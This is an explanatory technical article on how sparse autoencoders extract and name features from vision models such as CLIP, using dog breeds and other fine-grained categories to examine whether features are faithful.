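# Fine-Grained Concept Features in Sparse Autoencoders for Vision Models

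## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why are dog breeds a hard test of it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active units, called features, drawn from a dictionary that often holds thousands. Researchers use SAEs to study neural networks because many features seem to match one concept that a person could name, such as koalas or parrots. The method became popular with language models before researchers applied it to vision models, where anyone can look at the images that activate a feature.

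Beagles are a harder test of a feature than koalas because they resemble other breeds, while little else in an ordinary photo collection looks like a koala. If a feature responds most strongly to sixteen photographs of beagles, it may represent beagles, hounds with black, brown and white coats, or dogs on lawns, and the photographs may not be enough to tell which. Computer vision researchers use the term fine-grained categories for the many similar classes within a broader one, such as dog breeds, bird species and aircraft variants.

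### How a vision model turns an image into vectors

Most of the models in question are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 patches, each a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). The model multiplies each list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed width, then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The resulting vectors are the patch tokens. The model also adds one more vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It doesn't represent any part of the image and starts from the same learned values for every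 image.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. ViT-Large has 24 layers and represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each layer applies attention, which gives every token a weighted mix of information from all the others, and then a small network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector, and interpretability papers call this running sum the residual stream. By the last layer, the class token contains information from the whole image and serves as the image's representation. Each patch token keeps its place in the grid, but attention spans the full image from the first layer on, so in later layers the token for a patch on a beagle's ear can also hold information about the rest of the dog or the lawn.

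An SAE can work on class tokens or patch tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) mostly uses class tokens from several depths of one model. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) trains its SAE on patch tokens to find where in the image a feature is active.

### What training puts into the vectors

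The usual subject for vision SAEs is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs. The encoders turn image $i$ into a vector $u_i$ and caption $i$ into a vector $y_i$, both scaled to length 1, so that the dot product $u_i \cdot y_j$ is the cosine of the angle between image $i$ and caption $j$. Training lowers the loss

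$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

where $t$ is a learned scale. The left-hand term is small when image $i$ lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when caption $i$ lies closer to its own image than to the other images. With batches of 32,768 pairs, every step sets 32,768 true matches against roughly a billion false ones. To classify a new image, one encodes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and picks the closest.

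This objective pushes beagles and bassets apart only when a caption names the breed and something else in the batch is similar enough to be confused with it. A caption like "My dog at the beach" does nothing to separate them. Breed names were among the 500,000 search queries that Radford and colleagues used to gather the pairs, because the queries included every entry in WordNet. WordNet is the lexical database that also supplies the class names of ImageNet, the standard labelled image collection. They took up to 20,000 pairs per query, but that limit is little help in estimating how many captions a rare breed got.

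*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) proposed SigLIP, which drops the comparison across the batch and treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues used no captions. They trained a student network to match a teacher network's output for other crops of the same image and for patches masked out of the student's input. DINOv2 is a useful comparison because a breed feature in it cannot come from breed names in captions. Human categories still influenced it slightly, because Oquab and colleagues picked training images from the web by their similarity to curated collections, which included ImageNet and several fine-grained datasets.

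### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, meaning one of the 1,024 numbers in a token's vector, usually doesn't represent a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* shows a CLIP neuron that responds most strongly to images ranging from cellphones to rulers. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one.

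The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each property of its input as a direction in a vector space. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network that uses these can represent far more properties than it has neurons. However, because the directions are not exactly at right angles, the presence of one property also produces a weak signal along the directions of others, which is called interference.

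Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five properties in two dimensions, to see when storing extra properties is worth the interference between them. When the properties were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so a property at full strength also registers at 31% strength along each neighbouring direction. That is tolerable if neighbouring properties are seldom present at the same time. The experiment proves that superposition can happen in a neural network, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the result carries over to large networks.

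### The basic sparse autoencoder

If a vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this for language models, and the basic recipe for vision models is nearly the same. One freezes the model, runs many images through it and saves the vectors at some layer. Let $x$ be one such vector, with $d$ numbers. The encoder computes

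$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $m$ is the dictionary size, the number of features, and $z$ is a list of $m$ activations, one per feature. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix with $m$ rows and $d$ columns; each row is the pattern that one feature detects. $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$ are learned offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so that a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, and its column $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$: the vector that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ when it is active. Training lowers the loss

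$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i| .$$

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ chosen by the researcher. With a larger $\lambda$, fewer features are active and the reconstruction is worse. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every decoder direction, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long. TopK and Matryoshka SAEs change the activation function or the loss and keep the rest of the design.

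The expansion factor is $m/d$. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tests values from 1 to 64, and an expansion factor of 64 gives 65,536 features for a ViT-Large token.

The loss has no term for beagles or anything else a person would recognise. People name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate them most. Chiaburu and colleagues argue formally that an SAE's features are not guaranteed to match human concepts, even if it has many more features than dimensions, decoder directions almost at right angles and only a few features active at once. They regard these conditions as necessary at most.

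### What makes breeds difficult

Many vision SAEs learn from the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, which has about 120 classes for dog breeds and five for domestic cats. This version comes from an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, reports that the organisers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds for the 2012 contest to test finer distinctions, and gives the total as 120 breeds. However, the *IMAGENET 1000 Class List* included with the machine-learning package WekaDeeplearning4j has 118 domestic dogs, from number 151 (Chihuahua) to number 268 (Mexican hairless). *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses the same range for its "Dog" group. The dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog come just after this range, among the wolves, which may explain the difference.

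Many of the 118 breeds look very similar. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts look-alike classes into groups, including one with 27 classes of beagles, hounds, pointers, spaniels and setters and another with 26 classes of terriers. The hierarchy in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) separates Pembroke from Cardigan corgis and has miniature, standard and giant schnauzers. The schnauzers differ mostly in size, which a photograph may not show if there is nothing beside the dog. Photographs of a single breed also vary in the dog's age, pose and grooming, and in lighting. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), written for the dog-breed task of the 2012 contest, describes these small differences between classes and large differences within them, and adds that people without expert knowledge often struggle too. The labels also took more work. Russakovsky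 and colleagues note that it might take five annotators to agree reliably on a Burmese cat and far fewer to agree on a cat.

An SAE can lose small differences with little effect on its reconstruction error. Suppose, for illustration, that a beagle's vector has a part of length 10 that all dogs share and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that marks the breed. An SAE that rebuilds only the shared part captures 100/101 of the squared length, about 99%, but loses the breed completely. The sparsity penalty makes this worse. Let the breed part have length $a$, and let a feature point exactly along it with activation $z$. The feature's contribution to the loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero, and the SAE gets a lower loss by leaving the breed out. A coarse difference such as dog against aeroplane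 is easily large enough to avoid this, but a fine one such as the set of an ear may not be.

A result from outside the SAE literature suggests that an imperfect copy loses breed distinctions first. *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021) trains a student network to imitate an ImageNet classifier, using only altered versions of one photograph. The paper counts nine dog breeds among the ten classes where the student fell furthest behind, by 20 to 34 percentage points, though one of the nine, the dhole, is a wild species. It attributes the gap to the single photograph, which probably lacked the patterns that distinguish such classes. An SAE loses information for other reasons, so this result is at most a hint.

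Breeds are useful as a test because every image has a breed label. If someone claims that a feature means "beagle", anyone can count the images that contradict the claim.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers often ask whether a feature is faithful, and the word covers three different questions.

Label faithfulness is whether a feature's label matches what activates it. A feature labeled "beagle" should activate on beagles but not on foxhounds, and it should respond to the dog rather than to a leash or lawn that often appears with it. A label can also be unfaithful because the feature misses many examples of the concept. Cunningham and colleagues found a language-model feature that activated almost only on apostrophes but missed many of them, because other features covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

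Reconstruction fidelity measures how much of the original activation, and of the model's performance, the SAE as a whole preserves when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. As the arithmetic above shows, an SAE can score 99% on the activation and still fail completely on breeds, so performance has to be measured on breeds.

Causal role is about what the feature does to the output. The test is to change the feature and watch. Cunningham and colleagues changed activations from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ by replacing $x$ with

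$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in F} (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i ,$$

where $F$ is the set of features they edited. This leaves alone whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. When they removed the apostrophe feature, the largest effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, which fits its name and also narrows it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists top-activating inputs and interventions of this kind as two ways to interpret a feature. They can give different answers.

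Imagine a beagle feature in an SAE trained on CLIP's final image vectors. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class. The feature is active on 48 of the 50 beagles and on only one of the 100 Walker hounds and English foxhounds, the breeds most easily mistaken for them. On label faithfulness it does very well. Now set it to zero on the beagle photographs. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, the lead of the beagle caption over the foxhound caption changes by

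$$-z_i\; d_i \cdot (y_{\text{beagle}} - y_{\text{foxhound}}) .$$

If the decoder direction $d_i$ points towards what hounds have in common, both captions lose about the same amount, so the lead doesn't change and CLIP picks "beagle" as often as before. The feature detects beagles but adds "hound", so it fails the causal test. Cunningham and colleagues made this mismatch less likely by using the same weights for the encoder and decoder. The SAE equations in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and in Chiaburu and colleagues use separate encoder and decoder matrices, so the pattern that activates a feature need not resemble the vector it adds.

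## How are features extracted from a vision model and matched to a breed?

To get a beagle feature, researchers choose which of the model's vectors to use, train an SAE on them and then search its dictionary for the feature that best matches beagles. The breed can be missed at any of these steps.

### Choosing the vectors

The most convenient place to extract features is CLIP's final image vector, which *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) and *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) both use. This vector lies in the same space as CLIP's caption vectors, so one can compare a feature's decoder direction directly with the vector for the word "beagle". Other papers use a layer just before the end. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses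 the 11th of 12 layers, and *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses the 22nd of 24. Recognizing a breed depends on ears, coat and build together, so it makes sense to use a late layer, where attention has already combined information from many patches. However, the decoder directions at these layers are not in the same space as the caption vectors.

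The final vector comes from the class token in a vision transformer, so each feature has one activation per image, which can be compared directly with the image's breed label. Patch tokens give 196 more activations per image. They show where a feature is active, which helps to separate a dog from its background, but the breed label applies to the whole photograph. Lim and colleagues therefore score each image by the number of patches on which a feature is active. This gives a beagle that fills the frame a higher score than one in the distance. Training on patches also produces more features for parts and backgrounds. One feature that Lim and colleagues show responds to dogs' noses, which doesn't identify a breed.

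The training images affect which features an SAE learns, because it lowers its loss most by representing what appears in them often. Lim et al. and Kulkarni et al. train on ImageNet, where more than one image in ten shows a dog and about one in a thousand shows a beagle. Rao et al. and Zaigrajew et al. use CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images from the web. When Rao et al. built classifiers on their features, the largest gains over earlier methods were on photographs of scenes. They think CC3M represents the objects in scenes better than finer things such as animal body parts.

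Some evidence suggests that an SAE preserves fine distinctions that are common in its training images. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tested an SAE from the open-source toolkit Prisma that had been trained only on ImageNet. They replaced CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured CLIP's classification accuracy. Accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 89.1% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, but from 73.3% to 69.5% on flower species and from 24.6% to 22.9% on aircraft variants. ImageNet has many dog classes and very few flower classes, which would explain the pattern, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

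### Dictionary size and sparsity

The SAEs in these papers have between 4,096 and 65,536 features, which is in principle more than enough for 118 breeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that wider and sparser SAEs score better on a measure of how similar the images that activate each feature are. However, many of an SAE's features may never activate. Kulkarni and colleagues trained three SAEs with 65,536 features each, and in the one with the TopK design, only 12,571 features were active on any image.

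To keep few features active, an SAE may leave out the breed, as the earlier arithmetic showed. It may also merge concepts that often appear together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature composition and give the example of a single "red triangle" feature instead of separate features for red and triangles. The equivalent here would be a single feature for beagles on lawns.

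### How each design enforces sparsity

Suppose an SAE has only four features, for dogs, grass, beagles and cats. For one photograph, the encoder's pre-activations (its outputs before the activation function) are 3.1, 2.4, 0.3 and −1.0.

The basic SAE's sparsity penalty is called an L1 penalty. If the decoder directions are at right angles, the penalty lowers the best value of each activation by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda = 1$, parts of length 3.1, 2.4 and 0.3 get activations of 2.6, 1.9 and 0, so the beagle feature disappears and the other two are weaker than they should be. Zaigrajew and colleagues call this activation shrinkage and warn that it can hide subtle concepts.

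A TopK SAE has no penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. With $K = 2$, the step is

$$(3.1,\; 2.4,\; 0.3,\; -1.0) \;\rightarrow\; (3.1,\; 2.4,\; 0,\; 0),$$

and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + 3.1\,d_{\text{dog}} + 2.4\,d_{\text{grass}}$. The activations that survive keep their full size. The beagle feature is lost because two others are stronger, however large or small it is in absolute terms. With $K = 3$ it would survive at 0.3. With $K = 4$ there would still be only three active features, because ReLU sets the negative value to zero.

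TopK allows the same number of features for a plain photograph as for a crowded one. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $B \times K$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ images. Suppose a second photograph has pre-activations of 3.6, 2.8, 2.6 and 0.9. With two images and $K = 2$, the four largest values are 3.6, 3.1, 2.8 and 2.6, so the second photograph keeps three features and the first keeps only "dog". After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that an image's features don't depend on the other images in the batch.

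JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, and training penalizes the number of active features. If the thresholds were 1.0, 2.5, 0.2 and 0.5, the example would become 3.1, 0, 0.3 and 0, and the beagle feature would stay active even though it is much weaker than "grass". Separate thresholds should suit narrow concepts, which may add only a small vector, but the SAE still has to learn a low threshold for the breed.

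Matching pursuit is an older method that picks features one at a time. It finds the decoder direction closest to the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. The beagle vector from the earlier illustration has a part of length 10 that all dogs share and a part of length 1 that marks the breed. Suppose the dictionary has a pure "dog" direction, a pure "beagle breed" direction and a "terrier" direction that is mostly dog, with a cosine of 0.9 to the "dog" direction. The dot products with the vector are 10 for "dog", 9 for "terrier" and 1 for "beagle breed", so picking the top two gives "dog" and "terrier". Matching pursuit also picks "dog" first, but after subtracting the dog part, "terrier" scores 0 and "beagle breed" scores 1, so it picks "beagle breed" second. An ordinary SAE can learn encoder weights that avoid the mistake, but it has to choose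 all its features in a single pass, whereas matching pursuit needs one pass for each active feature.

### Two designs with the same name

Two groups have used the name Matryoshka SAE, after the nested Russian dolls, for different designs. Bussmann and colleagues nest dictionary sizes. They choose sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and require the first $m_1$ features to reconstruct the input as well as possible by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on. The loss is the sum of the errors:

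$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

plus a small auxiliary term. If $m_1$ is 100, those 100 features have to cover every kind of image, so "dog" is a better use of a place than "beagle". A beagle feature can come later in the dictionary, and because the "dog" feature still has to work without it, there is less to gain from switching "dog" off on beagles. Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on artificial data and language models, where reconstruction was slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs.

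Zaigrajew and colleagues nest sparsity levels by applying TopK several times to the same pre-activations, with $K$ rising from 64 to the full 6,144 features in their smallest ViT-L/14 model. Every level selects from the whole dictionary. The loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors at all levels. After training, they drop TopK and keep only ReLU. This design doesn't fix any feature as broad or narrow. A beagle feature could be among the 64 strongest in a close-up and rank much lower when the dog is small. The researchers expect low values of $K$ to capture coarse concepts and higher values to add detail, but TopK ranks features by strength, and stronger features aren't necessarily broader.

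They trained on CC3M and tested on ImageNet, using the final image vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14. The table gives their results for 6,144 features. The last column is the share of images for which an ImageNet classifier made the same prediction from the reconstruction as from the original vector.

| SAE | Activations equal to zero | Variance lost | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.001 | 55.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
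| L1, λ = 0.003 | 64.9% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| TopK, K = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| TopK, K = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Nested sparsity, more weight on low K | 82.9% | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Nested sparsity, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The nested design is clearly sparser than L1 at the same accuracy. Its advantage over TopK with $K = 256$ is less clear, since TopK has more zeros, the same accuracy and only a slightly larger error. However, TopK left about 300 features unused during training, compared with 4 and 22 for the two nested versions. None of these figures is specific to breeds, and the 1.3% of predictions that changed could include many that mistake one terrier breed for another.

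If 82.9% of activations are zero, about 1,050 features are active on a typical image, and the average feature is active on 17% of images. A beagle feature should be active on only 0.1% of ImageNet images. In an SAE like this, whether a feature is active is weak evidence of the breed, so one has to look at how strongly it is active.

### Matching features to breed labels

With labelled images, one can treat each feature as a beagle detector and count its mistakes. Precision is the share of the images activating the feature that show beagles. Recall is the share of beagle images that activate it. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

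$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

The imaginary beagle feature was active on 48 of ImageNet's 50 validation beagles and on one of the 100 Walker hounds and English foxhounds. If no other image activates it, its precision is 48/49, or 98%, its recall is 96% and its F1 is 97%. If it is also active on 0.1% of the other 49,850 validation photographs, the roughly 50 extra false positives reduce its precision to 48% and its F1 to 64%. A breed feature has to pass tests on both look-alike breeds and random images, because the first test would miss these false positives and the second would include too few foxhounds to show whether the feature confuses them with beagles.

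Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, automate the search. They count a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero and, for each labelled attribute, pick the feature with the highest F1. A larger dictionary has more features, so it is more likely that one will match an attribute by chance. To correct for this, they subtract the score of an SAE of the same size with random weights. It also helps to pick the feature on one set of photographs and report its F1 on another.

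Even the best single feature can match a breed poorly if the SAE has divided that breed among several features. Suppose one feature is active on 30 of the 50 beagles and nothing else, which gives an F1 of 75%. A second is active on 15 of the remaining 20 and on two foxhounds. If an image counts as a beagle when either feature is active, F1 rises to 93%. Klotz and colleagues search for such groups with a version of matching pursuit that works on yes-or-no values. It picks the feature that best matches the label, removes the images that feature covers, and repeats the search on the rest until F1 stops improving. They found that groups consistently matched labels better than single features.

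Label entropy starts from the feature's top images and measures how mixed their labels are. Lim and colleagues add up the feature's activations on the top images of each class $c$ and divide by the total, which gives a share $p_c$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c ,$$

in bits. If all 16 top images show beagles, the entropy is 0 bits. Four breeds with equal shares give 2 bits, and 16 different classes with equal shares give 4 bits. If beagles have three quarters of the activation and foxhounds one quarter, the result is 0.81 bits.

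Low entropy is a good way to find candidates, but it is calculated from only the top 16 images. A feature with 0 bits could be inactive on most beagles or active on thousands of other photographs. Entropy also doesn't reflect how similar the classes are. A feature whose top images are split evenly among four breeds of hound has the same entropy, 2 bits, as one split evenly among a beagle, a teapot, a bridge and a parrot. Lim and colleagues therefore also report the standard deviation of the class numbers. ImageNet's numbering roughly follows the WordNet hierarchy, so a feature for hounds has a small standard deviation even when its entropy is high.

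### Naming features with text

Labels can only be used to identify features for concepts that someone has labelled. To name features without labels, Rao and colleagues encode 20,000 common English words with CLIP's text encoder and give each feature the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's decoder direction. This is, in effect, the word CLIP would match to an image that consisted of that feature alone.

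In a user study to check the method, people looked at each feature's top images and judged whether the images shared a concept and, if so, whether the name fitted. Features whose directions were close to a word did well, while those far from any word often had no recognisable concept.

The method has trouble with narrow names because its vocabulary contains only single words, which rules out "Walker hound" and "giant schnauzer". Rao and colleagues show two features that were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added the right names to the vocabulary, the method chose them. When they instead removed the general word, it chose "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent bridge of the corresponding kind. Similarly, if "foxhound" is missing, a foxhound feature may be named "beagle", and nothing in the name would show that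 it was only the closest word available.

Adding all the breed names would not fully solve the problem, because a feature whose closest words are a list of dog breeds may simply represent dogs. Zaigrajew and colleagues found this when they used the same naming method with common words from image captions. To remove doubtful names, they required a cosine similarity above 0.42, a similarity at least twice that of the second-best word, and no more than one word per feature. In the model that gave more weight to sparsity, only 140 of 6,144 features passed, and 121 passed when it had 24,576 features. Breed features are especially likely to fail the second rule, because a good beagle feature will probably also be close to "hound" or "basset". If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.4, it fails. The small number of validated names is therefore weak evidence that breed features are rare.

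Matching is also difficult because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy somewhat different regions of their shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that SAEs trained on these vectors mostly learn features for images only or for text only. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) also reports poor alignment between the two. Naming an image feature therefore means comparing it with vectors of a different kind, and the absolute similarity depends on how one handles the gap. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the SAE's offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the word vectors, the best similarities were only about 0.2, so the 0.42 threshold makes sense only for their version of the calculation.

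*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels a feature using its activations instead of its decoder direction. The method runs a set of images through the model, records how strongly the feature is active on each, and uses CLIP to score every image against every word on a list. The feature gets the word whose scores are most strongly associated with its activations. This works for any layer and for models without a text encoder, such as DINOv2. However, the labels depend on how well CLIP distinguishes breeds. If CLIP gives images of beagles and foxhounds similar scores for both breed names, the choice between the names is close to arbitrary, even if the DINOv2 feature separates the breeds perfectly.

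Kulkarni and colleagues estimated how many concepts an SAE misses by using CLIP-Dissect to name its 65,536 features, then counting how many entries from several word lists were assigned to at least one feature. The SAE covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, even though it was trained on ImageNet images. These figures are rough. They can understate coverage because each feature gets only its best-scoring name, so "beagle" counts as missing if "hound" always scores slightly higher. They can also overstate it because every feature gets a name, even when the match is poor.

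### Adding the missing concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues respond to the gaps by letting the user specify concepts. They call the result a concept-bottleneck SAE, after an older type of model that predicts from a fixed list of named concepts.

They first train an ordinary SAE and score each feature on the strength of its CLIP-Dissect match and on its steerability. To measure steerability, they use LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP as its image encoder. They show LLaVA a white image, set the feature to a high value and ask for one word describing the picture. The steerability score is the similarity between LLaVA's word and the feature's name. Of all features, 38.7% had an above-average match and 43.9% had above-average steerability, but only 18.8% had both. That is close to the 17.0% expected if the two scores were unrelated, so a strong match barely helps to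 predict steerability.

They then keep the best 30,000 features and add a new unit for each concept on the user's list that the SAE lacks. A standard CLIP classifier scores the training images for each concept, and the new units learn to reproduce these scores. The new units, at most five of which are active at a time, also learn to correct errors in the reconstruction and to add vectors to it from which the same concepts can be recovered.

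The average CLIP-Dissect score rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and steerability from 0.198 to 0.261, while CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (73.8% against 74.1%). Most of the improvement comes from discarding weak features, since the 30,000 retained ones alone average 0.238 and 0.263. The new units have better matches, at 0.323, partly because they learned from CLIP's scores and a larger CLIP model then scored them. Steering with them doesn't always work. When Kulkarni and colleagues activated the "canine" unit, LLaVA answered "computer".

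With this method, one could train a unit for each of the 118 breeds. The training scores would come from CLIP, so the units would tend to confuse the same breeds CLIP does unless one used real breed labels instead. Such a unit could show that the model's vectors contain enough information to recognise a beagle, but not that an SAE learns a beagle feature without supervision.

### Doing without a separate autoencoder

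*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses words instead of a learned dictionary. Its vocabulary has the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions. For each image, SpLiCE searches for the smallest set of words whose vectors, with positive weights, add up to something close to CLIP's image vector. It first subtracts the average image vector and the average word vector to reduce the modality gap. Using 10 to 30 words per image preserves much of CLIP's classification accuracy, although the rebuilt vectors are not very close to the originals.

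Each SpLiCE component has a name from the start, so it doesn't have to be matched to one later, but a breed missing from the vocabulary can never appear. Bhalla and colleagues also remove words whose vectors have a cosine above 0.9 with another entry, which could eliminate the names of very similar breeds. They also drop two-word phrases whose vectors are close to the average of the two words' vectors. If "border terrier" were such a phrase, SpLiCE would have to describe the dog with "border" and "terrier".

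Sparse CLIP instead changes CLIP's own training. Qin and colleagues widen the final vectors of both encoders from 768 to 55,296 numbers and apply ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. They still train the model by comparing images with captions, and they add no sparsity penalty. Yet after training on 2.2 billion pairs, only 0.66% of the numbers are active on average, or about 365 per input. Each number serves as a feature, so there is no decoder and no reconstruction error.

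This model did about as well as an ordinary CLIP model of the same size on fine-grained categories. Both reached 93.1% on cat and dog breeds and 92.0% on cars, and the sparse model did better on aircraft variants, 53.7% against 50.8%. An even sparser version with 0.47% active lost only 0.2 points on breeds and cars but fell to 48.5% on aircraft. This suggests a limit to how sparse a model can be before it loses fine distinctions, though each figure comes from a single trained model. The wider vectors also add parameters, and Qin and colleagues don't know how much these contribute to the performance.

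Images and captions activate the same features in Sparse CLIP, so a feature can be named by the words that activate it most. Qin and colleagues use 98,619 words, including the first word of every WordNet entry, which should cover far more breeds than a list of common words. For most features, the top words match the top images, but the names can still be too narrow. One feature responds to the dog rose, a wild flower, but also to rose hips, the plant's red fruit. Earlier in training, it responded to red fruits and assorted animals. The original CLIP may not have the same features, because Sparse CLIP is a different model. Qin and colleagues caution that what they learn from it doesn't transfer directly to existing models.

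## What do the features for breeds, birds and aircraft look like?

Some SAE features seem to match a single breed or species, but many of the features active on a photograph of a dog represent something else. Four kinds of feature are easy to confuse because the top-activating images for any of them can all show the same breed. An identity feature responds to one fine-grained category, such as the Border terrier. A group feature responds to several similar categories, such as all terriers. A part or attribute feature responds to something the animal or aircraft has, such as a pale tail or a row of windows, whatever its category. A context feature responds to something else in the image, such as a lawn or a watermark.

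### Dog breeds in CLIP

In 2024, Hugo Fry trained one of the first SAEs for a vision model, using class tokens from a late layer of CLIP ViT-L on ImageNet's roughly one million training photographs. The SAE had 65,536 features, of which 26 were active per image on average, and its reconstruction explained 86% of the variance. However, the great majority of the features were of little use. They were active rarely and on unrelated images, and their encoder vectors were nearly identical. In a smaller version with 16,384 features, one photograph activated 6,458 of them.

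Some of the useful features were surprisingly abstract, such as taxidermy, animals eating other animals, and Italy. One of the top images for the Italy feature is a photograph of a dog, watermarked with a web address ending in ".it". Someone who saw only that photograph could easily mistake this context feature for a dog feature.

Fry also found a feature whose top images showed Border terriers. He worried that a feature's top images might share something other than the obvious concept, so he checked four features with feature visualisation, which generates an artificial image that activates a feature as strongly as possible. The image for a tennis feature contained rackets, wristbands and the letters "ATP", for the professional players' association. For a breed feature, a generated image can help to check that the feature isn't responding to a lawn or a leash. But it shows only what activates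 the feature most, not whether Norfolk terriers activate it almost as strongly.

Fry's other dog features mixed many breeds in their top images, so their label entropy was much higher than that of features for other classes. He took this as a sign that the SAE struggled to separate breeds. That may be right, but dog features would have higher entropy on average even if the SAE also had a perfect feature for every breed. A feature for dogs in general can have top images from 16 different classes, while an equally general feature for koalas has an entropy of 0 because ImageNet has only one koala class.

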